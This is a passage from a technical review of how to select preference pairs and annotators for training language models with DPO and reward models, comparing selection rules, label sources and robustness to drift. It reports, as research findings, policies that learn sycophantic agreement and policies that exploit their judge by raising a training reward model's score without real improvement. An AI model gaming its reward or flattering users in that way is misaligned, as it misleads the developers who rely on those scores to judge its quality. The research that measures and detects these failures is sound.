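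Using more models helped somewhat. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew the two responses in each pair from different tiers, without using a judge. The average gain improved for three of the four policies they trained, in the best case from 0.8 to 2.0 points, but remained well below the gain from judged data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a related danger, that a policy can learn a habit of agreeing with users from pairs unrelated to agreement.

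### Searching for a large gap

*ActiveUltraFeedback* searches for pairs with a large gap among responses from many models, and then pays for a label to confirm the winner. It processes 64 prompts at a time:

1. Thirty open models, with between 0.5 and 671 billion parameters, each respond to the prompt.
2. An ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen 4-billion-parameter model scores every response. The mean and standard deviation of the scores give each response a range of plausible rewards.
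3. A selection rule picks two of the 30 responses.
4. A large Qwen 3 model judges the pair. It rates both responses from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the higher average wins.
5. The ensemble trains on the labels collected so far.

Three of the rules come from research on dueling bandits, a class of problems in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses two options and learns only which one won. The options here are responses. To see how the rules differ, take three responses:

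| Response | Mean reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| B | 1 | −1 to 3 |
| C | −1 | −1.5 to −0.5 |

*InfoMax* chooses the pair whose win probability has the widest range, which is A and B. Their reward difference could be anywhere from −1.5 to 3.5, so the probability that A wins ranges from 18% to 97%. *Double Thompson sampling (DTS)* again looks for two likely winners, but draws each response's reward from its range instead of from a randomly chosen head. Since C can never have the highest draw, DTS also picks A and B. *MaxMinLCB* picks A, the response with the best worst-case chance against any opponent, and pairs it with B, the opponent most likely to beat it under pessimistic assumptions.

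The researchers added two rules that look for a large gap. *Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS)* works as follows:

1. Draw a random reward for each response from its range and take the response with the highest draw.
2. Draw again and take the response with the lowest draw.
3. If the two are the same response, repeat the second step.

In the example, DRTS picks A and C nearly three quarters of the time and B and C most of the rest.

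*DeltaUCB* involves no random draws:

1. For every ordered pair, subtract the bottom of the second response's range from the top of the first's.
2. Choose the pair with the largest result.

For A over C this gives $2.5-(-1.5)=4$, and for B over C it gives $3-(-1.5)=4.5$. DeltaUCB therefore chooses B and C, because B might be excellent.

For comparison, the researchers used random selection, two rules that need extra judgements, and DeltaQwen, which always labels Qwen 3 32B's response as better than Qwen 3 0.6B's. Under the UltraFeedback rule, the judge rates four random responses, and the rule pairs the best with one of the others. Under MaxMin, the judge rates all 30, and the rule pairs the best with the worst.

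They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on each rule's dataset, once with DPO and once as a reward model. The DPO column shows the average gain on four benchmarks, where the untrained model scored 0.506. The reward-model column shows the gain on RewardBench 2, a test of whether a reward model recognizes better responses, where the starting score was 0.290. The gap is the difference between the winners' and losers' average judge ratings.

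| Rule | Average gap | DPO gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin | 3.32 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DRTS | 2.78 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.59 | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.63 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Random | 0.96 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.94 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| InfoMax | 0.51 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 0.27 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 0.18 | +0.016 | +0.230 |

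In the DPO results, all four rules with a gap above 1.6 gained at least 0.111, and no rule with a gap below 1 gained more than 0.046. With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs were enough to beat 60,000 random ones.

DTS was the best rule in Dwaracherla and colleagues' experiments, but their goal was a reward model that could find the best of many responses. DTS finds strong responses here too, with an average winner rated 4.86 out of 5. But the average loser was rated 4.58, so DPO trained the model to make good responses less likely.

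### How far the results carry over

The reward-model gains from DRTS and DeltaUCB are less certain than the DPO gains. Over five random seeds, DRTS averaged +0.277 on RewardBench 2 and DeltaUCB +0.282, almost the same as random selection's single result of +0.278. The average DPO gains over five seeds were +0.114 for DRTS and +0.101 for DeltaUCB, still more than twice the gain from random selection. The researchers also used benchmark scores to tune the ensemble's settings for each active rule, separately for DPO and reward modelling, while random selection had no such settings.

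The DPO advantage also depends on the training loss. The researchers repeated the comparison with IPO and with SimPO, a DPO variant that uses no reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of a response.

| Training loss | Random | DRTS | DeltaUCB | DeltaQwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.046 | +0.127 | +0.120 | +0.137 |
| IPO | +0.123 | +0.158 | +0.126 | +0.098 |
| SimPO | +0.166 | +0.181 | +0.175 | +0.145 |

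With the full dataset, switching from DPO to SimPO helped random selection more than any selection rule did. The standard deviation between SimPO runs was 0.015, so DRTS's lead with SimPO could easily be due to chance. DRTS and DeltaUCB still reached their best scores with fewer pairs, which matters if labels are the main expense.

A large gap also requires bad responses to choose from. When the researchers kept only the 15 largest models, the DPO gain from DRTS fell from +0.112 to +0.017. With only the five largest and five smallest models, the gain was +0.090. A developer can therefore generate a third as many responses and keep most of the gain, but only if some of those responses come from weak models.

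The frozen model under the ensemble was already a strong reward model, so the rules relied from the start on much more information about preferences than the new labels provided. In a new domain without such a model, the early gap estimates would be worse.

### Two kinds of margin

A pair of responses can have a large quality gap but a small implicit margin if the policy hasn't yet learned the difference. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap under a reward model the explicit margin. It notes that earlier studies found benefits from large explicit margins, while Yang and colleagues (2024) found benefits from small implicit ones. The two findings are compatible because the same pair can have both.

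Huang and colleagues therefore take the explicit margin and subtract the size of the implicit margin, $m$:

$$|r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)|-|m|$$

This "alignment potential" is high when the reward model scores the two responses very differently and the policy scores them almost the same. Taking absolute values also keeps some of the reward model's mistakes from inflating the score. In one example, the reward model favoured a wrong answer by 6.2 while the policy favoured the right one by 5.5. Without absolute values, the mislabelled pair would score $6.2+5.5=11.7$ and look extremely valuable. With them, it scores only 0.7, below the dataset's average of about 1.3. However, the formula gives an equally low score to a pair on which the policy is confidently wrong, and such a pair would be worth training on.

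Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B on the top 40% of pairs by each measure. Alignment potential gave better results than either margin alone or a random 40%. It uses a reward model's scores for both responses, so in this experiment it reduced training time but not the number of labels needed.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* puts more weight on the quality of the winning response than on the gap between the two responses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, however, DTS's DPO gain was less than a fifth of DRTS's, even though its winners had higher ratings (4.86 against 4.75). Good winners are evidently not enough if the losers are nearly as good. Geng and colleagues' finding that the winner's quality stops mattering beyond the policy's own level may explain the difference.

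Close calls can still be useful with a different loss. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) split UltraFeedback's response pairs into three groups by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained on 5,000 pairs from each group. DPO did worse as the gap got smaller. They then tried using DPO only on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, ordered from the largest gap to the smallest, before training the model simply to imitate the winners in the remaining 7,387 pairs.

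With Llama-3-8B, this raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 9.4% under ordinary DPO to 14.4%, but lowered the Arena-Hard score from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method was also sensitive to the threshold. When the researchers treated every pair with a gap below 1.5 as a close call, the AlpacaEval win rate was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

Pang and colleagues' method is a reason to keep close pairs that a developer already has, but a weaker reason to buy labels for such pairs. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating either should have much the same effect, so the annotator's choice hardly matters.

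### What a label adds when the gap is known

The two rules can both hold if close calls are better for training a reward model and clear contrasts are better for training a policy directly. A simple calculation shows why this might be true. Suppose one response is better by $\Delta$ units of reward and wins with probability $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. At the start of DPO training, every pair has the same weight, so assume each one moves a small, fixed amount of probability from the loser to the winner. A correct label then raises the average reward in proportion to $\Delta$, and a wrong one lowers it by as much, so the expected benefit is proportional to $\Delta(2p-1)$.

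| Reward difference | Information for a reward model, $p(1-p)$ | DPO benefit with one human label | DPO benefit if the better response is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 1.52 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 3.86 | 4 |

Close calls give a reward model the most information but do nothing for the policy, which gains most from clear contrasts, where the label is easiest to predict. Values in the table's last column are never lower than those in the column before it, because people sometimes pick the worse response. If the developer knows which response is better, a human label can only add noise.

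The evidence supports this explanation for DPO, but its account of reward models is too simple. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, DTS and MaxMinLCB chose the closest calls and produced worse reward models than random selection, while MaxMin chose the largest gaps and did better than random. DeltaQwen produced the worst reward model, probably because its training data contained responses from only two models. Variety in the responses seems to matter more for a reward model than the size of the gap. Zhao and Jun's rule also selects for uncertainty, which is different from closeness, because a reward model can be uncertain about a pair with a large gap if it has had little relevant training data.

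Whether the developer knows the gap before labelling is at least as important. DeltaQwen gave the best DPO result without any labels. Geng and colleagues found something similar when they had GPT-4o relabel their best size-based dataset. GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of pairs, and reversing the labels on the rest only changed the average benchmark score from 63.4 to 62.9. At $1.30 each, human labels for one pair on each of Tülu 3's 271,000 prompts would cost about $350,000, and these results give little reason to expect that they would produce a better policy.

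A predicted gap can be wrong in ways that matter, though. *ActiveUltraFeedback* replaced its judge's ratings with scores from a reward model that did better than the judge on RewardBench 2, and the resulting policies were significantly worse. If a prediction rests on length or formatting, as it could with Curci and colleagues' pairs, more unlabelled pairs would only reinforce that bias, while human labels on cases where the longer response is worse would correct it. A developer could look for such mistakes by having people label 200 randomly chosen "certain" pairs, which would cost $260. If they disagreed with 5% of the predictions, the standard error of that rate would be 1.5 percentage points.

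These results suggest using human labels to train a reward model and pairs with large reward gaps to train the policy. Annotators would label pairs whose winner is in doubt. The reward model would then pick the best and worst of many responses to each prompt, and the policy would train on those pairs without further labels. Asghari and colleagues' information-directed exploration already works much like this. It requests labels for the pairs with the highest variance and also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. Nobody has compared it with DRTS using the same candidates and the same number of human labels, so it isn't clear whether this division saves labels or only makes better use of a strong reward model.

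## Choosing whom to ask and what people can answer reliably

The selection rules so far assume that an annotator's chance of picking the better response depends only on the difference in reward, but it also depends on how hard the responses are to judge. If one of two long answers contains a subtle error, the reward difference may be large, but an annotator with five minutes might not find the error. A selection rule can then rate the pair as highly informative even though the annotator is more or less guessing.

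### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the Bradley–Terry model. If $p$ is the probability that an annotator prefers the first response, then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b+a\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward difference the annotator would find after careful study, $a$ is the attention the pair receives, and $b$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the longer answer. With $a=1$ and $b=0$ this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. But because $a$ can vary from pair to pair, an even split can mean either that the two responses are equally good or that nobody noticed the difference. Even when $b=0$, the labels depend only on $a\Delta$, so collecting more labels can't separate the two cases.

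Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0. In one version, annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. This could happen if A is long and technical while B and C are short, so that only B and C are easy to compare. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair gets the same number of labels, the Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A because B beats C much more often than A does.

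The ranking also depends on which pairs the developer selects. With unlimited labels, and C's reward fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are:

| Share of labels on A–B, A–C and B–C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third each | 0.98 | 1.11 | B |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 1.09 | 1.00 | A |
| None, 50%, 50% | 0.40 | 2.00 | B |
| 50%, 50%, none | 0.40 | 0.00 | A |

The third row is the worst case. An optimal design could produce something similar because it infers some reward differences instead of measuring them. A rule that concentrates on pairs whose winner is uncertain, such as Zhao and Jun's, would do better here. It would probably keep selecting A and B for comparison until the ranking was correct.

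Low attention also makes each label less informative, by a factor of $a^2$. For a pair with a reward difference of 1, Xing's lower bound implies that identifying the better response with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 4 labels if $a=1$ and at least 82 if $a=0.2$. Giving annotators more time may therefore be better than buying more labels. If doubling the time per pair raised $a$ from 0.2 to 0.4, the same budget would buy half as many labels, each with about four times the information.

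Limited evidence suggests that attention distorts real preference data. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairs of language models and found more inconsistency around cycles, such as A–B–C–A, than chance would produce if each model had a single score ($p=0.008$). But the inconsistency was small and could also arise from combining votes by different people on different prompts. Counting ties as half wins weakened the result to $p=0.06$.

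A second dataset measured attention more directly, using a visual task in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their sensitivity to the true difference varied by a factor of six. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest, so response time gave some information about the size of the difference, which the choice alone barely did. Annotation platforms usually record response times already, but someone still needs to test whether these times help distinguish close pairs of language-model responses from pairs with hidden differences.

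### How often people agree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets with several human labels per pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even though the researchers excluded pairs on which no one had more than a slight preference. Weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

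On many of these pairs, some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other. This happened on 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. When Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in a sample of disagreements, the length and detail of the responses played a part in 38% of MultiPref cases and 44% of HelpSteer2 cases. Factual or other errors played a part in only 14% and 24%. If people divide evenly by taste, a single reward function can match their labels only by predicting a probability near 50%, as it would for two equally good responses.

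The difficulty of a pair matters too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One answer drew on stored personal information and the other didn't. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later:

| First judgement | Chose the same response again |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (59%) |

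The 15-point difference has a standard error of about 11, so it is weak evidence on its own. It also measures people's agreement with themselves rather than with each other. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern between annotators. They agreed less when the systems being compared were close in quality, and substantially more when the researchers kept only three clearly different systems.

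*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that a typical annotator routinely scored similar responses to similar prompts at least 15 points apart, so replacing a few careless annotators won't solve the problem.

### Matching annotators to pairs

If annotators know different subjects, a developer can choose the person and the pair together. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, let an annotator's reliability factor $c$ vary by topic, so that someone can be reliable on law and poor at mathematics. The annotator then prefers the better response with probability $p=\sigma(c\Delta)$. The method extends the greedy D-optimal rule by scoring every combination of pair and annotator:

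$$c^2\,p(1-p)\;z^\top M^{-1}z$$

As before, $z$ is the difference in features between the two responses and $M$ is the information collected so far. After each label or batch of labels, the method re-estimates the rewards and rescores the combinations.

Liu and colleagues prove that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative. Reliability raises $c^2$ but also makes the answer more predictable, which lowers $p(1-p)$. The product of the two shows the effect:

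| Annotator's reliability | Reward difference of 1 | Reward difference of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.420 | 0.001 |

On the clear pair, the expert almost always picks the better response, so the label shows little about how much better it is. The novice sometimes picks the worse one, and how often that happens reveals the size of the gap. For any pair, the most informative annotator would choose the better response about 92% of the time.

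Liu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers to compare answers to legal questions. That conclusion depends heavily on knowing $c$. If the novice's reliability is uncertain, frequent mistakes could mean either a small reward difference or a poor annotator, the ambiguity Xing describes. The conclusion also depends on the novice's mistakes being random, but they would be systematic if novices shared a preference for confident answers. The table suggests that it is safer to send experts the close pairs, where their labels are most valuable.

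In a simulation with 20 annotators, five topics and 1,000 labels, the error in the estimated reward parameters was 3.30 when annotators and pairs were chosen at random, 2.16 when the method chose only the annotators, 1.48 when it chose only the pairs, and 1.25 when it chose both. The results changed little when the researchers gave the method inflated values of $c$.

Gains were smaller in a test on real preferences from PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of responses in their own conversations with language models. Liu and colleagues sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, and estimated each group's reliability on each topic from existing preferences. They then trained reward models on 5,000 selected labels and had each model pick the best of two to four responses to a question. The responses picked by the model trained with joint selection had an average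 human rating of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for random selection. With larger batches, the averages were 69.8 for joint selection and 69.3 for random selection. Choosing only the pairs did worse than random selection in both cases.

These differences are statistically significant but small, and estimating reliability requires additional labels. PRISM participants rated only their own conversations, so the data can't show how someone from another group would have answered the same question.

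### Dividing labels between people and a judge

Since a judge's labels are so much cheaper, a developer can have a judge label everything and use people only where they add the most. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this routing in *Hybrid Preferences*. The difficulty is finding the judge's mistakes without checking every label. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, do it with a reward model:

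1. GPT-4o labels all the pairs, and a reward model trains on its labels.
2. The method ranks the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with the labels it has just learned from.
3. At the bottom of the ranking, where the reward model clearly prefers the other response, the method reverses the label automatically. People label the pairs just above those.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the judge's labels that the old model agreed with most. The process then starts again from the ranking.

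The idea behind the ranking is that the judge gets most easy pairs right, so the reward model learns the general pattern, and labels that break it are likely to be wrong. The final reward model relabels the whole dataset for DPO. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the resulting policies against the SFT model:

| Labels used for DPO | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
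| GPT-4o, plus human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels on all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF used human labels on 6% of the dialogue pairs and 7% of the summaries, the same number as the random baseline. But the baseline only mixed its human labels with GPT-4o's, without filtering the data or relabelling it with a reward model. When the researchers turned off RLTHF's filtering and its repetition of human labels, the reward model's accuracy on dialogue was 75.8% after five rounds of targeted labelling, compared with 87.7% for the full method and 75.7% without any human labels.

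The human labels in this experiment also seem to have been unusually consistent. RLTHF's final reward model agreed with 91.8% of them on the dialogue data, compared with 74% for Anthropic's reward model on its original dataset. With ordinary annotators, attention would be a problem for the method. The pairs that confuse a judge may also confuse people, and RLTHF treats each human answer as correct and then repeats it.

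A developer can also use human labels to improve the judge. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the developers gave their judges up to eight labelled examples retrieved from a trusted set, along with nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) study a related problem, how to divide a budget between correct answers and preferences between AI outputs, and choose the mix that minimizes the variance of the final estimate.

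How well a model judge can replace people depends on whose opinion the developer wants. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that one model's estimate of a group's view was about as accurate as the average of three to five people's labels. A single person's label can be far from the group's average, but averaging more people's labels reduces that error. A model's error comes mainly from its bias, so asking the same model again barely helps. With enough people, the average of their labels is therefore more accurate than the model's estimate.

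Judges do much worse on personal preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a judge that could see the user's stored information predicted the user's clear preferences only 59.6% of the time. It chose the personalized answer far more often than users did. A simple model trained on fewer than 300 comparisons from other users reached 72.8%.

### Whose preferences the model learns

Liu and colleagues' method chooses annotators by reliability, assuming that they all share the same underlying reward function and differ only in how consistently they follow it. It therefore also treats someone with different values as unreliable. Their estimated $c$ falls towards zero, and the selection rule mostly stops choosing them.

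Majority voting also hides minority opinions, because a three-to-one vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predicted about as clear a winner when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority label didn't fix this. A reward model that predicts a distribution of rewards for each response was better at identifying divisive pairs.

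Ding and colleagues make the division of the budget explicit. Their method, welfare-aware preference acquisition (WAPA), starts with AI-generated labels for every person and decides which to replace with human ones. Each person $i$ has a score $U_i$, which is 1 minus the average squared error of their labels. The value of asking person $i$ about prompt $j$ is roughly

$$w_i\,(U_i+0.5)^{\rho-1}\,\frac{s_{ij}}{m}$$

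Here $s_{ij}$ is the squared error of the current label, estimated from the predictions of three other language models, and $m$ is the number of prompts. The weight $w_i$ gives priority to chosen people, and $\rho$ controls how much extra weight goes to people whose labels are poor. If $\rho=1$, they get none. If $\rho=-5$, a correction for someone with a score of 0.77 counts about 1.6 times as much as an equal correction for someone with a score of 0.87.

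The researchers tested WAPA in the same simulation as BAL-PM. For the synthetic personas from Africa, the average scores, as percentages, were:

| Labels | Everyone | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated only | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| 20% replaced at random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
| WAPA, equal weights, $\rho=1$ | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| WAPA, double weight for the priority group, $\rho=-5$ | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

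The priority group was a random tenth of the personas. Doubling its weight while leaving $\rho$ at 1 gave the group more than a third of the budget and lowered the scores of the worst-served personas. Setting $\rho$ to −5 reversed part of that drop.

These priorities had much less effect on the trained policy than on the labels. After DPO, WAPA recovered 75–86% of the average improvement that correct labels for every pair would have given. But among personas included in training, changing the priorities moved each measure by at most 0.13 points, while WAPA beat random selection by at least 0.37. The policy could read each persona's profile, so it may have generalized from one persona's labels to similar personas. The experiment is good evidence for correcting the labels most likely to be wrong, but it only weakly supports the claim that dividing the budget differently changes whom the policy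 serves well.

### Asking about one quality at a time

A single annotator can have conflicting judgments about a pair of responses. If a user asks how to pick a lock, one response might explain it and the other refuse. The annotator may think the first is more helpful and the second less harmful, but a single preference label records only which consideration mattered more to them.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, treat each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question. For each objective, a small added set of weights on a language model learns to predict the answer. The method then multiplies two quantities:

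- the difference between the policy's predicted preference and the predicted answer for that objective
- how far the policy's gradient for the pair points in directions that earlier questions about the same objective haven't covered

Suppose the predicted chance that the first response wins is 90% for helpfulness and 10% for harmlessness. The policy's prediction must differ from at least one of these by 40 points or more, so pairs on which the objectives conflict tend to score highly. However, the score is zero when the policy and the predictor both give 50%, even if neither has learned anything about the pair.

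The researchers trained three models with 1,800 labels each, using reward models in place of annotators. The table compares the method with choosing questions at random on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. Win rates are against the initial policy, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | Average reward: random / selected | Lower of the two rewards: random / selected | Win rate: random / selected |
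|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.37 / 10.72 | 5.43 / 6.74 | 65.9% / 70.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.27 / 8.71 | 3.79 / 7.66 | 66.5% / 76.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.42 / 9.66 | 8.54 / 9.13 | 58.7% / 59.3% |

On datasets with four or five objectives, the gains in average reward over choosing questions at random were mostly too small to distinguish from noise. The reported variation comes from repeated evaluations, so it doesn't include differences between training runs.

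Some earlier methods discard conflicting pairs as noise. When Vu and colleagues excluded these pairs, the average reward fell for all three models on all three datasets. Without this exclusion, conflicting pairs made up 50–60% of the pairs their method chose on PKU-SafeRLHF.

The budget in these experiments counts every answer as one label. But a person who has just read two long responses could answer a second question about them much faster than the first, so asking human annotators about both qualities whenever they read a pair may be cheaper.

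## Keeping training robust to wrong labels and drift

A developer can choose the pairs and annotators well and still end up with a worse policy. An offline policy can drift towards responses that nobody labelled, an online policy can learn to exploit its judge, and either can learn from wrong labels. These failures look different during training and need different remedies.

### When an offline policy leaves its data

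In Song and colleagues' example with three responses, the DPO loss stayed at its minimum even when a response outside the dataset had 90% of the probability. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, explain what is missing when DPO trains offline. Let $a(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Near the start of training, the DPO loss is roughly a constant, plus a term that falls as the gap between winner and loser grows, plus a penalty proportional to

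$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(a(y_w)-a(y_l)\big)^2\Big]=\mathrm{Var}[a(y)]$$

The equality holds if one model writes both responses independently. If that model is the current policy, the penalty pushes the policy in the same direction as a KL penalty would. A response that has become too likely appears among the samples with a high $a$, and the penalty lowers its probability. If the reference model wrote the responses, the penalty applies only to those responses. The penalty is zero whenever they have all become less likely by the same factor, even if the policy now almost never writes them.

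Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that the offline penalty pushes down the probability of both responses in a pair, and does so more strongly as the policy drifts. Their algebra shows that offline DPO lacks a restraint, but not that the penalty moves probability to responses outside the dataset. The gradient contains a term that pushes both responses down, but also an opposing term. For a policy with a separate parameter for every response, the two terms cancel exactly in the parameters of responses outside the data.

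Their remedy is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. It multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

$$w=\min\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\ \epsilon\right)$$

Pairs that the current policy might still write keep their influence, and the others lose it. In Song and colleagues' example, the weight is 0.64 under the intended policy and 0.0064 under the one that writes the unlabelled response nine times out of ten. No pair contains that response, so the method can't pull probability back from it. The updates shrink as the policy moves away from the data, much like stopping training early. The cap $\epsilon$ is necessary because small changes in token probabilities multiply over a long response.

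Nguyen and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on Reddit summaries, with labels from a reward model. With a weak KL penalty ($\beta=0.01$), DPO and most of its variants peaked after 30–40% of the data, then got worse as the KL divergence kept rising. The weighted version improved or stayed level. On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, GPT-4 judged the weighted version's responses better than the dataset's chosen responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval, the weighted version scored 6.3%, DPO 5.8%, and χPO, a variant with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model, 6.9%. The gains are modest, and the method assumes that the reference model generated the pairs, which is often false for public datasets. Since DPO peaked so early, a developer might get much of the benefit by saving several versions of an ordinary DPO policy during training and testing each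 on held-out prompts.

### When the drift breaks the output format

Drift is easiest to see when a program can check the output. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns requests such as "make it warmer" into two coordinates for an audio equalizer. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with offline DPO and with GRPO, which samples new responses during training. The table gives the share of outputs in the correct format.

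| $\beta$ | DPO, 0.5B | DPO, 1.5B | GRPO, 0.5B | GRPO, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 47% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 69% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 10% | 94% | 100% |

The first row isn't good evidence about DPO, because with $\beta=0$ the DPO loss is constant and the model should learn nothing. The other rows show a large difference, but fresh responses may not be the only cause. GRPO is a different algorithm, and its training gave a reward of −1 whenever the model wrote malformed output. With DPO, the model could learn to avoid malformed output only from examples in the dataset. Online DPO with the same penalty would be a fairer comparison.

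Stylianou and colleagues also ran DPO after GRPO, on pairs that came mostly from the GRPO-trained policy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's format compliance then stayed at 100% in four of five settings and fell to 78% in the other. Starting from a policy that already follows the format, and training on data that matches that policy, seems to reduce the risk of losing the format but not remove it.

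### When an online policy exploits its judge

Fresh responses prevent this kind of drift only if the judge scores them correctly. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) found that online DPO did worse than offline DPO when they trained EuroLLM-9B on its own responses. The reward model that scored those responses was built on a multilingual model, but its preference training was only in English. On seven Danish tasks, offline DPO gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model and varied more.

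Zhang and colleagues blame a feedback loop in which the policy finds and amplifies the reward model's biases, but they didn't test this explanation and call the result suggestive. The offline run also had the advantage of choosing its pairs from 64 responses per prompt, while the online run chose from 16. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8 for the best of 16. The paper also cites a theoretical result that online DPO reduces to imitating the winning responses. Imitating the highest-scoring responses in Danish raised the model's average by only 0.1 points, so this explanation fits the result equally well.

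*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer sign of exploitation. In one experiment, Qwen3-0.6B wrote four responses to each prompt and a frozen reward model ranked them. After training, the reward model preferred the policy's response to the SFT model's on 61.7% of prompts. But when GPT-4 compared the policy's responses with the preferred responses in the dataset, the policy's won 5.9% of the time, the same rate as the SFT model's. A score that rises under the judge used in training but not under another judge is a warning sign of exploitation.

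### What happens when a weak teacher labels new responses

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) tested the same judge on old and new responses. The judge, a small "weak teacher", is trained on 30% of a dataset's human labels and then labels the other 70%. The method weights each pair's loss by $2p-1$, where $p$ is the teacher's estimated probability that the response it chose is better. This worked well offline. With a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 7-billion-parameter policy, a separate reward model preferred the trained policy's responses to the SFT model's in 75.2% of comparisons, compared with 71.1% when human labels replaced the teacher's.

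The researchers then used a teacher of the same size inside an online DPO loop with Qwen2.5-3B:

| Judge in the online loop | Helpful and harmless dialogue | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Public reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
| Weak teacher | 56.3% | 44.1% |
| Weak teacher, weighted by confidence | 55.1% | 46.2% |

Both judges have about half a billion parameters, so size can't explain the gap. On summaries, the policies trained by the weak teacher did worse than the SFT model. Weighting by confidence hardly helped, presumably because on unfamiliar responses the teacher's confidence was no more reliable than its choices. Afzali and colleagues found that the policy's responses were quite different from those in the dataset, and concluded that such a judge needs to be updated continuously as the policy changes.

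Their comparison with offline training is less clear because the paper gives two sets of offline results for this policy. One is 61.3% and 56.6%, identical to the results for a different model, and the other is 73.3% and 62.7%. The weak teacher did better offline in either case.

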